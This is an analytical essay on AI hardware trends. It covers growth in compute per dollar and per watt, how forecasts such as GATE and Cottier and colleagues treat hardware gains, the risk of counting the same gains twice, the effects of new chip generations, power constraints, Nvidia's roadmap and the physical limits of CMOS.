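Dividing the annual growth in compute by the annual growth in cost should give the annual gain per dollar, but 4.2 ÷ 2.4 is 1.75, well above any of the main hardware trends. Google's TPUs seem to explain much of the excess. Google doesn't sell them, so Cottier and colleagues used estimated costs of around $5,000 per chip, about half the price of a comparable GPU. Without TPUs, training costs grew about 2.9 times a year, which lowers the gain per dollar to 1.45. This is only a rough check, since the two growth rates cover different models and years.

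Estimates of how fast training runs are getting longer also differ. Cottier and colleagues cite growth of 1.2 times a year, while Epoch AI's breakdown of growth in training compute since 2018 uses 1.53. With 1.2, the factors in the decomposition above would no longer multiply to 4.2.

Faster hardware progress also raises the estimated cost of current training, even though it makes future training cheaper. Cottier and colleagues assume that performance per dollar grows 38% a year and that existing chips lose value at a matching rate, so a chip keeps 72% of its value after one year. They count the value that chips lose during a training run as the cost of the run. A new $30,000 chip used for 100 days adds about $2,650 to that cost. If performance per dollar grew by 49% a year, the same 100 days would cost about $3,280.

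### What forecasts have assumed

Published forecasts have mostly assumed hardware gains somewhat below 40% a year.

| Forecast or model | Assumed gain per dollar | Gain after ten years at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) | about 27% a year | 11× |
| *GATE* (2025) | 27.5% a year at the start | 11× |
| *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) | about 32% a year, implied by its trends | 16× |
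| Cottier and colleagues (2024) | 38% a year, used for depreciation | 25× |

The most sceptical is *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023), an essay on the chance that AI will be able to do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less by 2043. It compares Nvidia's eight-GPU servers and finds that the H100 version offered 2.1 times as many FLOP/s per dollar as the A100 version, which came out about three years earlier. At that pace, the gain over 15 years would be about 38 times, and the essay forecasts a gain of between 10 and 100 times.

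So far their rate has been slightly too low. At 27% a year, performance per dollar would have risen 1.9 times between early 2023 and late 2025. Epoch AI's series rose 2.1 times with the GB300's 8-bit or 16-bit speed, and 2.5 times with its 4-bit speed. Small differences in the rate compound, so fifteen years at 40% would give a gain of 156 times, above the top of their range.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also argued that progress was already slowing, since FLOP/s per dollar had risen 4.1 times from the V100 server to the A100 server and only 2.1 times in the next step. But they used the A100's peak for sparse matrices, which is twice its dense peak, and the V100 has no sparse mode. With dense figures, the first increase is about 2.0 times and the slowdown disappears. Their evidence on manufacturing is stronger, because the number of transistors per dollar doubled in the first step and didn't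 rise in the second.

Their hardware assumption affects their conclusion less than this might suggest. They think AI needs to become about 100,000 times cheaper per unit of human work, and they expect most of that reduction, if it happens at all, to come from AI that needs less computation than a brain. Raising the hardware gain from 38-fold to 156-fold adds a factor of about four, which is only about an eighth of the needed reduction on a log scale.

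Hardware gains matter more at the low end of the estimates of training compute. One low estimate uses an approach from Ajeya Cotra's 2020 work on "biological anchors", which compares training an AI system with the computation a human brain does as a person grows up. It gives about 10³⁰ FLOP, which would have cost around $700 billion in 2023. A 38-fold hardware gain reduces that to $18 billion, and a 156-fold gain reduces it to $4.5 billion. The high estimate, 10³⁵ FLOP, would remain unaffordable with either gain.

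In *GATE*, Epoch AI's economic model, hardware efficiency initially grows by 27.5% a year, but the rate then depends on research spending. Leaving aside physical limits, the model uses

growth rate of H = θ × H^(−0.077) × R^0.14

where *H* is the number of FLOP a year that a dollar of hardware provides, *R* is yearly spending on hardware research and θ is a constant. Doubling research spending raises the growth rate from 27.5% to about 30%. Progress also gets harder as chips improve. To keep the rate at 27.5% while *H* rises 38-fold, research spending would have to rise about 7.4-fold from its starting level of $100 billion a year.

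The exponents come partly from Tom Davidson's 2023 model of AI progress. Davidson estimated from GPU data for 2006 to 2022 that hardware efficiency doubles about five times for each doubling of research effort. *GATE* assumes that money turns into research effort with steeply diminishing returns, which lowers the figure to about 1.8 doublings for each doubling of spending. In a model like this, hardware gains depend on spending, so an AI boom that raises research budgets also speeds up hardware progress, and a collapse in investment slows it.

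Rapid growth in spending can also make chips more expensive. *GATE* includes an extra cost for expanding the world's stock of compute quickly, because factories and suppliers can't keep up. If that cost rises with the square of the expansion rate and the industry needs about a year to adjust, doubling the stock in one year costs 1.5 times the normal hardware price, and tripling it costs twice the normal price. Epoch AI considers even steeper costs plausible. Market prices during a boom already include part of this effect, so a forecaster who takes the hardware trend from them shouldn't subtract the full effect.

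Pilz and colleagues project from their trends that the leading supercomputer in June 2030 will perform 2 × 10²² FLOP/s at 16 bits and have a hardware cost of $200 billion. At Colossus's performance per dollar, the same machine would cost about $700 billion. Without the hardware gain, the 2030 system would therefore cost several times what a few large companies already spend in a year, instead of about the same amount.

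### Counting the same gain twice

The opposite mistake is to add a hardware gain to a figure that already contains it. The falling cost of training an image classifier is a simple example. According to Pilz, Heim and Brown, training one to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a 200-fold drop. They also report that the performance per dollar of GPUs doubled about every two years, which makes a factor of 4 over the period. Better algorithms and other savings must then account for the rest:

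200 ÷ 4 = 50

A 50-fold gain in four years means that the required compute halved every eight and a half months, which is close to a separate estimate of nine months for ImageNet algorithms. A forecaster who attributed the whole 200-fold drop to algorithmic progress and then multiplied by the hardware gain would count hardware twice and get an 800-fold drop.

The same problem arises with the prices of AI services. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) combined old price lists with benchmark results to measure how the cost of reaching a given score had changed since April 2024. For models that offered the best score for their price, that cost fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year on science and mathematics questions.

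Better chips, better algorithms and thinner profit margins all contributed to that drop. To reduce the effect of margins, Gundlach and colleagues looked separately at open-weight models. Anyone can download these models and offer them as a service, so competition should keep their prices close to cost. They then divided the price trend for these models by the trend in hardware prices, which Rahman estimated in 2024 at about 30% a year. This left an algorithmic gain of about 3 times a year.

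If algorithms contribute a factor of 3 a year and hardware a factor of 1.3, service prices fall by a factor of 3.9 a year. Attributing that whole decline to algorithms and then multiplying by the hardware gain again gives 5.1. After four years, the forecast would overstate the total price decline by a factor of almost three.

The hardware trend is the weak point in this method. It measures peak throughput per dollar, but companies that run models pay rents or ownership costs, and new chips often improve inference by more than they improve peak throughput. If the hardware gain for inference was larger than 1.3, the algorithmic gain was smaller than 3. But rents on one-year H100 contracts fell from about $2.35 an hour in spring 2024 to $1.70 in October 2025, so a dollar bought about 1.25 times as much chip time each year. For providers that kept using the same chips, 1.3 is only slightly too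 high.

Hardware's share of the price decline also varies with model quality. Gundlach and colleagues found that prices fell by a factor of 31 a year for the highest scores on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and by a factor of only 1.7 a year for the lowest. A hardware gain of 1.3 times a year accounts for about half of the slower decline on a log scale and less than a tenth of the faster one.

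None of these figures measures algorithmic progress in frontier training. A developer can make a service cheaper to run by training a small model to imitate a large one, but this doesn't make the next frontier model cheaper to train. *GATE* instead cites studies of training, in which the compute needed for a fixed result halves every 9 to 16 months, an efficiency gain of 1.7 to 2.5 times a year.

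Lower precision is another gain that can end up in a forecast twice. When developers move from 16 to 8 bits, a forecaster can count the faster arithmetic as a hardware gain or treat the new training method as an algorithmic gain. Either works if the forecast uses it consistently. Suppose 16-bit performance per dollar grows by 40% a year for four years and the switch to 8 bits adds a one-off gain of 1.5 times. The total is

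1.4⁴ × 1.5 ≈ 5.8

If both the hardware and the algorithm estimate include the switch, the total becomes 8.6. If neither does, it is only 3.8.

Pilz and colleagues use 16-bit speeds for their main trends and forecasts partly because a trend that includes lower precision would imply that formats will keep getting narrower. That assumption would be risky. In their data, lower precision added a factor of about 1.11 a year for company systems, or roughly 1.9 over the study's six years, which is about what a single switch from 16 to 8 bits would give. Extending the trend for another six years would require a second switch, to 4 bits, with a full doubling in useful speed, which current 4-bit training doesn't deliver.

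### Entering a new generation as a delayed step

Cottier and colleagues acknowledge that they model hardware as improving continuously, although it improves in steps with each new generation of chips.

Over short periods, a smooth growth rate can differ greatly from actual gains. At 40% a year from early 2023, performance per dollar would have risen 66% by the third quarter of 2024, just before Blackwell arrived. In Epoch AI's spending-weighted series, it rose 12%.

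A more realistic forecast must include when each generation becomes usable for large training runs, how large its gain is and what share of the fleet it replaces. Suppose a developer spends the same amount on chips every year and keeps each chip for four years. It starts with four units of compute from a single generation. New generations go on sale at the start of years 1 and 3, and each doubles performance per dollar. The developer waits a year to buy each one, until it is reliable enough for large runs. In years 1 to 4, its purchases add 1, 2, 2 and 4 units, while one old unit retires each year.

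| End of year | Smooth gain applied to the whole fleet | Smooth gain on new chips only | Delayed steps on new chips only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 1 | 5.7 | 4.4 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 8.0 | 5.4 | 5.0 |
| 3 | 11.3 | 7.2 | 6.0 |
| 4 | 16.0 | 10.2 | 9.0 |

All three columns assume that performance per dollar doubles every two years. Applying the gain to chips the developer already owns causes the largest error, overstating the developer's compute by almost 80% at the end of year 4. The delay matters most in the first year, when the new generation adds nothing.

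Old chips are less of a problem when budgets grow fast. If the developer doubled its spending every year and each year's chips were 1.4 times better, the latest year's purchases would supply about 65% of its compute. The delay still matters, because a larger budget doesn't make an unreliable new system ready sooner. For a developer that rents its chips, the relevant date is when its contracts include the new generation.

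A smooth rate of improvement is usually good enough for a forecast ten years ahead, because a one-year delay shifts the whole curve without changing its slope. It is better to forecast next year's largest training run from the chips the developer already has.

### Who benefits when compute gets cheaper

Pilz, Heim and Brown distinguish two simultaneous effects of cheaper training. The *access effect* is that a given level of performance costs less over time, so more developers can afford it. The *performance effect* is that a given budget buys better performance over time.

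Suppose a capability takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train, or $80 million worth of H100 time at 40% utilisation. A developer with $8 million can't afford it. If only hardware improves, by 40% a year, the smaller developer reaches the capability after 6.8 years. By then, the developer with $80 million can afford 10²⁷ FLOP, still ten times as much as the smaller one. If both developers also benefit from the algorithmic gains of 1.7 to 2.5 times a year, the smaller one needs 1.8 to 2.7 years. Better algorithms therefore spread existing capabilities faster than better chips do, but neither closes the gap in compute by itself.

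In practice, the gap has often widened because the leaders also spend more each year. If the larger developer's budget grew 2.4 times a year and the smaller one's stayed the same, the gap would grow from 10-fold to almost 140-fold in three years. The gap between company and public supercomputers has widened more slowly. The leading company systems grew 2.7 times a year and the leading public ones 1.9 times, although both groups bought chips from Nvidia and its competitors. By March 2025, El Capitan, the US government's largest system, had 22% of Colossus's performance.

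A lead in compute doesn't always produce a useful lead in performance. Pilz, Heim and Brown give the example of programs that read handwritten digits, which have been over 99% accurate since the early 2000s. Extra compute gives the leader almost no benefit there, and others catch up. In trading or other direct competition, even a small advantage can be worth a great deal. A leader can also end its own advantage by publishing its model's parameters, which lets others use the model without paying to train it.

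The basic version of the argument assumes that everyone benefits equally from better hardware, but recent chip prices don't fit this assumption well. Developers who kept renting H100s on one-year contracts got no hardware gain between spring 2024 and April 2026, while the largest buyers were installing Blackwell systems. In such periods, the performance effect continues for the leaders, but the access effect depends almost entirely on better algorithms.

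The two effects also matter for safety rules. Pilz, Heim and Brown expect dangerous capabilities, such as help with designing biological weapons, to appear first in the largest investors' models and reach others later. They argue that governments should oversee those investors closely and prepare defences before the capabilities spread. A rule that covers every training run above a fixed number of FLOP will apply to cheaper and cheaper runs. If FLOP per dollar grows 40% a year, hardware gains alone would lower the cost of a 10²⁶ FLOP run from $80 million to about $15 million in five years. The rule would then apply to many more developers, but better algorithms would also let some of them reach the same capability with runs below the threshold.

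## How long can the gains continue?

Chips could do roughly 200 times as many operations per joule before reaching physical limits. At recent rates of improvement, that would take more than a decade. Growth in throughput per dollar could slow much sooner, because several of the methods behind past gains work only once.

### What remains of each past gain

Between the P100 of 2016 and Rubin in 2026, 16-bit peak throughput per chip rose about 190-fold. Hardwareluxx's *Feynman mit GPU-Stacking, C-HBM4 und Rosa-CPU* lists 336 billion transistors for Rubin, spread over two dies. If each die is about as large as the A100's, the gain splits into

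2 (dies) × 1.35 (area per die) × 8.1 (transistors per area) × 8.6 (throughput per transistor) ≈ 190

Narrower formats added to this. Rubin's 4-bit peak is almost nine times its 16-bit peak.

Number formats have the clearest limit. Going from 4 bits to 1 allows only two more halvings, which would raise peak throughput about fourfold but give a much smaller useful gain. Even with the better rounding method in *QuEST*, training at 4 bits worked slightly better than training at 3. With current methods, a format narrower than 4 bits would raise peak throughput without making training cheaper. Developers have more to gain from using 4-bit arithmetic well, since most of its extra speed still goes unused in training.

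Huang's law also depends heavily on narrower number formats. In Nvidia's 2024 version, as Del Sozzo and colleagues describe it, throughput rises a thousandfold in eight years, from the P100's 16-bit peak to the B200's 4-bit peak with sparse matrices. Without the fourfold gain from the format and the twofold gain from sparsity, yearly growth falls from 138% to 84%. Another fourfold gain from narrower formats would require one-bit arithmetic.

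At 16 bits, throughput per transistor has not risen since the H100, but there may still be room to improve it. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) calculates that the H100 has about 148,000 transistors for every 16-bit operation it completes per clock cycle. If a third of the chip serves those operations, each one uses about 49,000 transistors, while a bare 16-bit multiplier might need 4,800. A more specialised chip could close part of this tenfold gap, but it would run fewer kinds of program. Much of the remaining gap comes from control logic and storage that any practical chip needs.

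Transistor density is still rising. A Rubin die holds 168 billion transistors, 62% more than the 104 billion on a Blackwell die about two years earlier. But Morgan Stanley estimates that the price of a GPU rises from roughly $35,000 for the GB300 to $55,000 for Rubin, so buyers would get only about 3% more transistors per dollar. That figure is weak evidence about manufacturing costs, because selling prices also reflect Nvidia's margin and the cost of memory. From the H100 to the GB200, transistors per dollar of chip price rose by about 80% although the manufacturing process barely changed.

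Dies are already close to the largest size that chip-printing machines can make, so Nvidia now adds more dies instead of enlarging them. A second identical die doubles throughput, but it also roughly doubles the silicon, memory and power, so it does little for throughput per dollar. Large dies also waste silicon. Del Sozzo and colleagues report that the full Hopper die has 18,432 units for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, while the GPUs on sale use 16,896 or 14,592. The spare units let Nvidia sell dies with defects, but this leaves 8% to 21% of the units unused.

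Memory is harder to improve by shrinking transistors. *「銅配線はまだ重要か？ 答えはYesだ」 NVIDIA CEOジェンスンが語った2028年ロードマップとNVLink 8の衝撃* (Ohara, 2026) describes a 2021 paper in which Nvidia's researchers predicted a severe bandwidth shortage for this reason. They attributed 28% to 30% of the running time of deep-learning programs to limited memory bandwidth. Unlimited bandwidth would then make those programs about 1.4 times as fast, which is a useful gain but smaller than most past generations delivered.

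### When a site runs out of power

Electricity accounts for only about a tenth of the hourly cost of owning an H100, so buyers rarely choose a chip because of a high power bill. They may choose one because of a shortage of power, since an owner who can't get more megawatts for a data centre can add compute only by installing chips that do more per watt.

Rising budgets make this more likely, because a dollar's worth of chips draws about as much power as it used to. Spending on the leading AI supercomputers has grown 1.9 times a year, and their power demand must grow at about the same rate unless performance per watt improves faster than performance per dollar.

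Del Sozzo and colleagues cite an estimate that GPUs use about 40% of the power in AI data centres. At a 100-megawatt site, that would be about 40 megawatts. The throughput figures are peaks, in billions of billions (10¹⁸) of operations per second.

| Chip | Chips at the site | 16-bit throughput | 8-bit throughput |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 57,000 | 57 | 113 |
| GB200 | 33,000 | 83 | 167 |
| Rubin | 17,000 to 22,000 | 70 to 89 | 304 to 389 |

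A GB200 is 2.5 times as fast as an H100, but at a site with a fixed power supply, replacing every H100 with GB200s raises 16-bit throughput by only 47%. Replacing the GB200s with Rubin could lower 16-bit throughput by as much as 16% or raise it by as much as 7%. The range is wide because the sources for Rubin's power draw are poor. At 8 bits, Rubin roughly doubles the site's throughput.

Measured training results are similar. Vera Rubin trained DeepSeek-V3 1.94 times as fast as the GB300. If the GB300 draws 1,100 watts, Rubin did between 0.93 and 1.19 times as much training per watt of rated chip power as the GB300. The GB300 probably draws more than 1,100 watts in the rack, which would raise both ends of that range.

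A power shortage also shortens the useful life of old chips. An H100 may still earn more than it costs to run, but at a site with no spare power, it uses electricity that a newer chip could use to do more work. The owner may therefore replace it early and lose its remaining value.

### Two trends in performance per watt

Rahman (2024), in *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year*, gives Epoch AI's estimate for leading GPUs and TPUs, a doubling about every two years. It puts the H100 at 1.4 trillion 16-bit operations per second per watt and Meta's own accelerator, MTIA, at 2.1 trillion. Del Sozzo and colleagues find growth of 55.4% a year among each year's top-performing Nvidia GPUs. That figure follows almost exactly from their separate trends for throughput and rated power:

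1.687 ÷ 1.086 ≈ 1.55

The two per-watt trends probably differ for the same reasons as the throughput trends. Del Sozzo and colleagues follow only Nvidia and combine Tensor Cores with ordinary arithmetic, so their rate includes the 2017 jump. They don't compare the two per-watt trends.

The starting year matters a great deal here too.

| Comparison | Measure | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| P100 (2016) to GB200 (2024) | 16-bit | 53% |
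| V100 (2017) to GB200 (2024) | 16-bit | 26% |
| V100 (2017) to Rubin (2026) | 16-bit | 17% to 20% |
| V100 (2017) to Rubin (2026) | Bit-operations | 28% to 31% |

The growth rate halves if the trend starts one year later, after Tensor Cores arrived. Both published trends therefore look too high as forecasts for Nvidia's next chips. Even counting Rubin's faster low-precision formats, growth since the V100 has been about 30% a year.

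The power needed for future supercomputers depends heavily on how fast efficiency improves. Pilz and colleagues project a 2 × 10²² FLOP/s supercomputer for June 2030. Assuming GPUs use 40% of its total power, it would need about 24 gigawatts at the GB200's efficiency. If efficiency grew by 40% a year from the end of 2024, the supercomputer would need about 4 gigawatts. At 26% a year, it would need about 7.

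### What chip designers have announced

Nvidia plans a new GPU architecture about every two years and an updated product every year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia updates data center roadmap with Rosa CPU and stacked Feynman GPUs* (2026).

| Chip | Planned year | Announced design | Public training tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubin | 2026 | Two dies, 288 GB of memory | 1.4 to 1.94 times the GB300's speed |
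| Rubin Ultra | 2027 | Four dies, 1 TB of memory | None |
| Feynman | 2028 | Stacked dies, custom high-bandwidth memory | None |

Rubin Ultra is due to go into a new rack called Kyber, which holds 144 GPU packages. Tom's Hardware expects at least four times the performance of a 72-package Blackwell rack. But Kyber would have 576 dies, four times the Blackwell rack's 144, so a fourfold gain would require no improvement in the dies. The estimate also doesn't show performance per dollar or per watt. If each die drew as much power as a Rubin die, the GPUs in one rack would use 520 to 660 kilowatts.

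The planned increase in memory is more promising. Rubin Ultra has twice as many dies as Rubin but about 3.5 times the memory, so each die gets about 1.7 times as much. Its larger rack could also raise utilisation on mixture-of-experts models, as the 72-chip rack did.

Feynman is much harder to assess. As of April 2026, Nvidia had disclosed only two features of the GPU itself, die stacking and custom memory, according to Ohara. Stacking places circuits closer together but also concentrates their heat. Hardwareluxx notes that Nvidia has not explained how it will cool the stacked dies. Feynman systems will be able to use optical as well as copper links. Ohara also reports that Nvidia plans a 1,152-GPU system based on Kyber racks.

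The schedule may slip. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin*, reports rumours that the 144-package Kyber rack will arrive in 2028 instead of 2027. Jensen Huang promised "giant amounts" of Vera Rubin but did not address the rumours. Nvidia said in July that its roadmap was intact, and Multiplayer.it's *NVIDIA smentisce le indiscrezioni sui ritardi di Rubin e Kyber* reports that the company denied any delay to Rubin Ultra or Kyber.

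AMD, Nvidia's main GPU rival, is also moving to whole racks. Hardwareluxx reports that AMD planned to launch its Helios rack in 2026 to compete with Nvidia's.

### The physical upper bound

Mainstream processors use a type of transistor circuit called CMOS. These circuits lose energy mainly when transistors switch, when signals charge the wires between them, and when current leaks through transistors that should be off. Ho and colleagues estimated the lowest possible energy for each kind of loss, assuming 4-bit arithmetic at ordinary temperatures.

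For switching, they used

operations per joule = 1 ÷ (energy per switch × transistors switched per operation)

*Landauer's limit* is the minimum energy physically required to erase one bit. A reliable transistor needs perhaps 10 to 100 times more. Ho and colleagues used a range of 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules per switch, and 30 to 3,000 switches per operation. The midpoints of these ranges on a log scale give 1.9 × 10¹⁶ operations per joule. Including the energy lost in wires and through leakage lowers the estimate to 4.7 × 10¹⁵.

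Wires are especially hard to improve. The energy needed to charge a given length of wire depends on its capacitance, which has barely changed in one or two decades. Better insulating materials could reduce capacitance by a factor of about four at most, and many of them are too brittle to survive chip manufacturing.

Ho and colleagues put the combined limit at about 200 times the efficiency of 2023 processors, with a range of 50 to 1,000 times. At 40% growth a year, a 200-fold gain takes 16 years, and gains of 50 to 1,000 times take 12 to 21 years.

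The gap may not have narrowed since then. A factor of 200 implies that the chips of 2023 did about 2.4 × 10¹³ 4-bit operations per joule. That matches the H100's 16-bit efficiency scaled to 4 bits, if the energy per operation falls with the square of the number of bits. Real 4-bit hardware has been less efficient. Rubin's peak is 1.5 to 1.9 × 10¹³ operations per joule, which puts the limit 240 to 310 times higher.

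*GATE* turns this energy limit into a limit on compute per dollar. The model rounds the energy limit to 5 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule and assumes that electricity falls from 10 cents to 1 cent per kilowatt-hour. A dollar then buys 3.6 × 10⁸ joules:

5 × 10¹⁵ × 3.6 × 10⁸ ≈ 10²⁴ FLOP per dollar

Spread over ten years of use, that gives 10²³ FLOP a year for each dollar, about 100,000 times the H100's 10¹⁸.

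That comparison overstates the possible gain, because the ceiling is for 4-bit operations and the H100 figure is for 16-bit ones. Converted to 16 bits by the model's own method, the ceiling is about 10²², or 10,000 times the H100 figure. The calculation also leaves almost nothing to pay for the chip. If electricity remained about a tenth of the total cost, the ceiling would fall by another factor of ten.

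Epoch AI acknowledges that the estimate is very uncertain. It may be impossible to combine the best energy efficiency with the lowest energy price, and some other bottleneck may stop progress first. *GATE* therefore allows any ceiling from 10²¹ to 10²⁵, or 1,000 to 10 million times the H100's level.

In the model, growth slows gradually on the way to the ceiling:

growth rate = unconstrained rate × (log ceiling − log *H*) ÷ (log ceiling − log starting *H*)

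Growth in compute per dollar falls to half its unconstrained rate when compute per dollar is halfway to the ceiling on a log scale. The ceiling has only a small effect over ten years. With an unconstrained rate of 27.5% a year, compute per dollar rises about 11-fold without a ceiling, 9-fold with the default ceiling and 8-fold with the lowest one. Whether engineers can keep up the unconstrained rate matters much more over the next decade than the exact ceiling.

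Other estimates mostly agree about the distance to the limit. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* gives about a hundredfold gain in efficiency with current technology and a millionfold gain near Landauer's limit. Forethought relies on Epoch AI's figure of 200 for current technology, so this is not independent support. *Reversible* circuits, which recover energy instead of releasing it as heat, could in principle go further, but Ho and colleagues leave them out because they would require a substantial hardware redesign.

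Sandia National Laboratories' *Limits of CMOS and Prospects for Adiabatic/Reversible CMOS* (2023) is more pessimistic about conventional chips, describing their efficiency as "fast approaching practical limits". Such limits can stop progress long before theoretical ones do. The presentation promotes reversible circuits as the alternative, so its speakers have some reason to stress the limits of conventional chips.

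### Reasons to expect more growth or less

Advanced packaging is the most promising technical source of further gains. According to figures Ho and colleagues collected, fetching a 16-bit number from external memory takes as much energy as about 530 operations. Shorter connections to memory, such as those Nvidia might achieve with stacked dies, could reduce that energy use. Training would benefit less than this ratio suggests, because large matrix multiplications use each fetched number many times.

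Competition could lower prices without any technical progress. In 2017, Nvidia's best GPU had 5.1 times the 16-bit throughput of AMD's. By 2025, AMD's MI355X was 12% ahead of Nvidia's B300, though its rated power was 27% higher. Del Sozzo and colleagues don't expect this to threaten Nvidia's position, partly because Nvidia's software is still better and more widely used. A cut in Nvidia's margin from 75% to 50% would give buyers a one-time gain worth about two years of growth.

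Del Sozzo and colleagues, however, doubt that the trends they measured will continue. They argue that narrower formats and multi-die GPUs are short-term solutions that may soon bring diminishing returns. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expect most future gains to come from chip design, because they see no real successor to the silicon transistor. For his doctorate, Sanders researched several possible replacements, including magnetic and photonic computing. Lowering the voltage of silicon transistors is one of the best ways to save energy. But designers can't lower it much further without increasing leakage, because at room temperature a silicon transistor needs at least 60 millivolts at its control terminal to change the current tenfold.

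The weakness of this argument is that past growth also came from one-time changes, such as the introduction of Tensor Cores. A forecaster in 2016 who extended the trend in ordinary arithmetic would have missed most of the next decade's gains. Another change of that size is possible, but none of the published plans includes one. Without one, growth in 16-bit throughput per dollar will probably fall below 40% a year. Buyers who can train at 8 or 4 bits can gain more, because they can still learn to use speed that the newest chips already offer.
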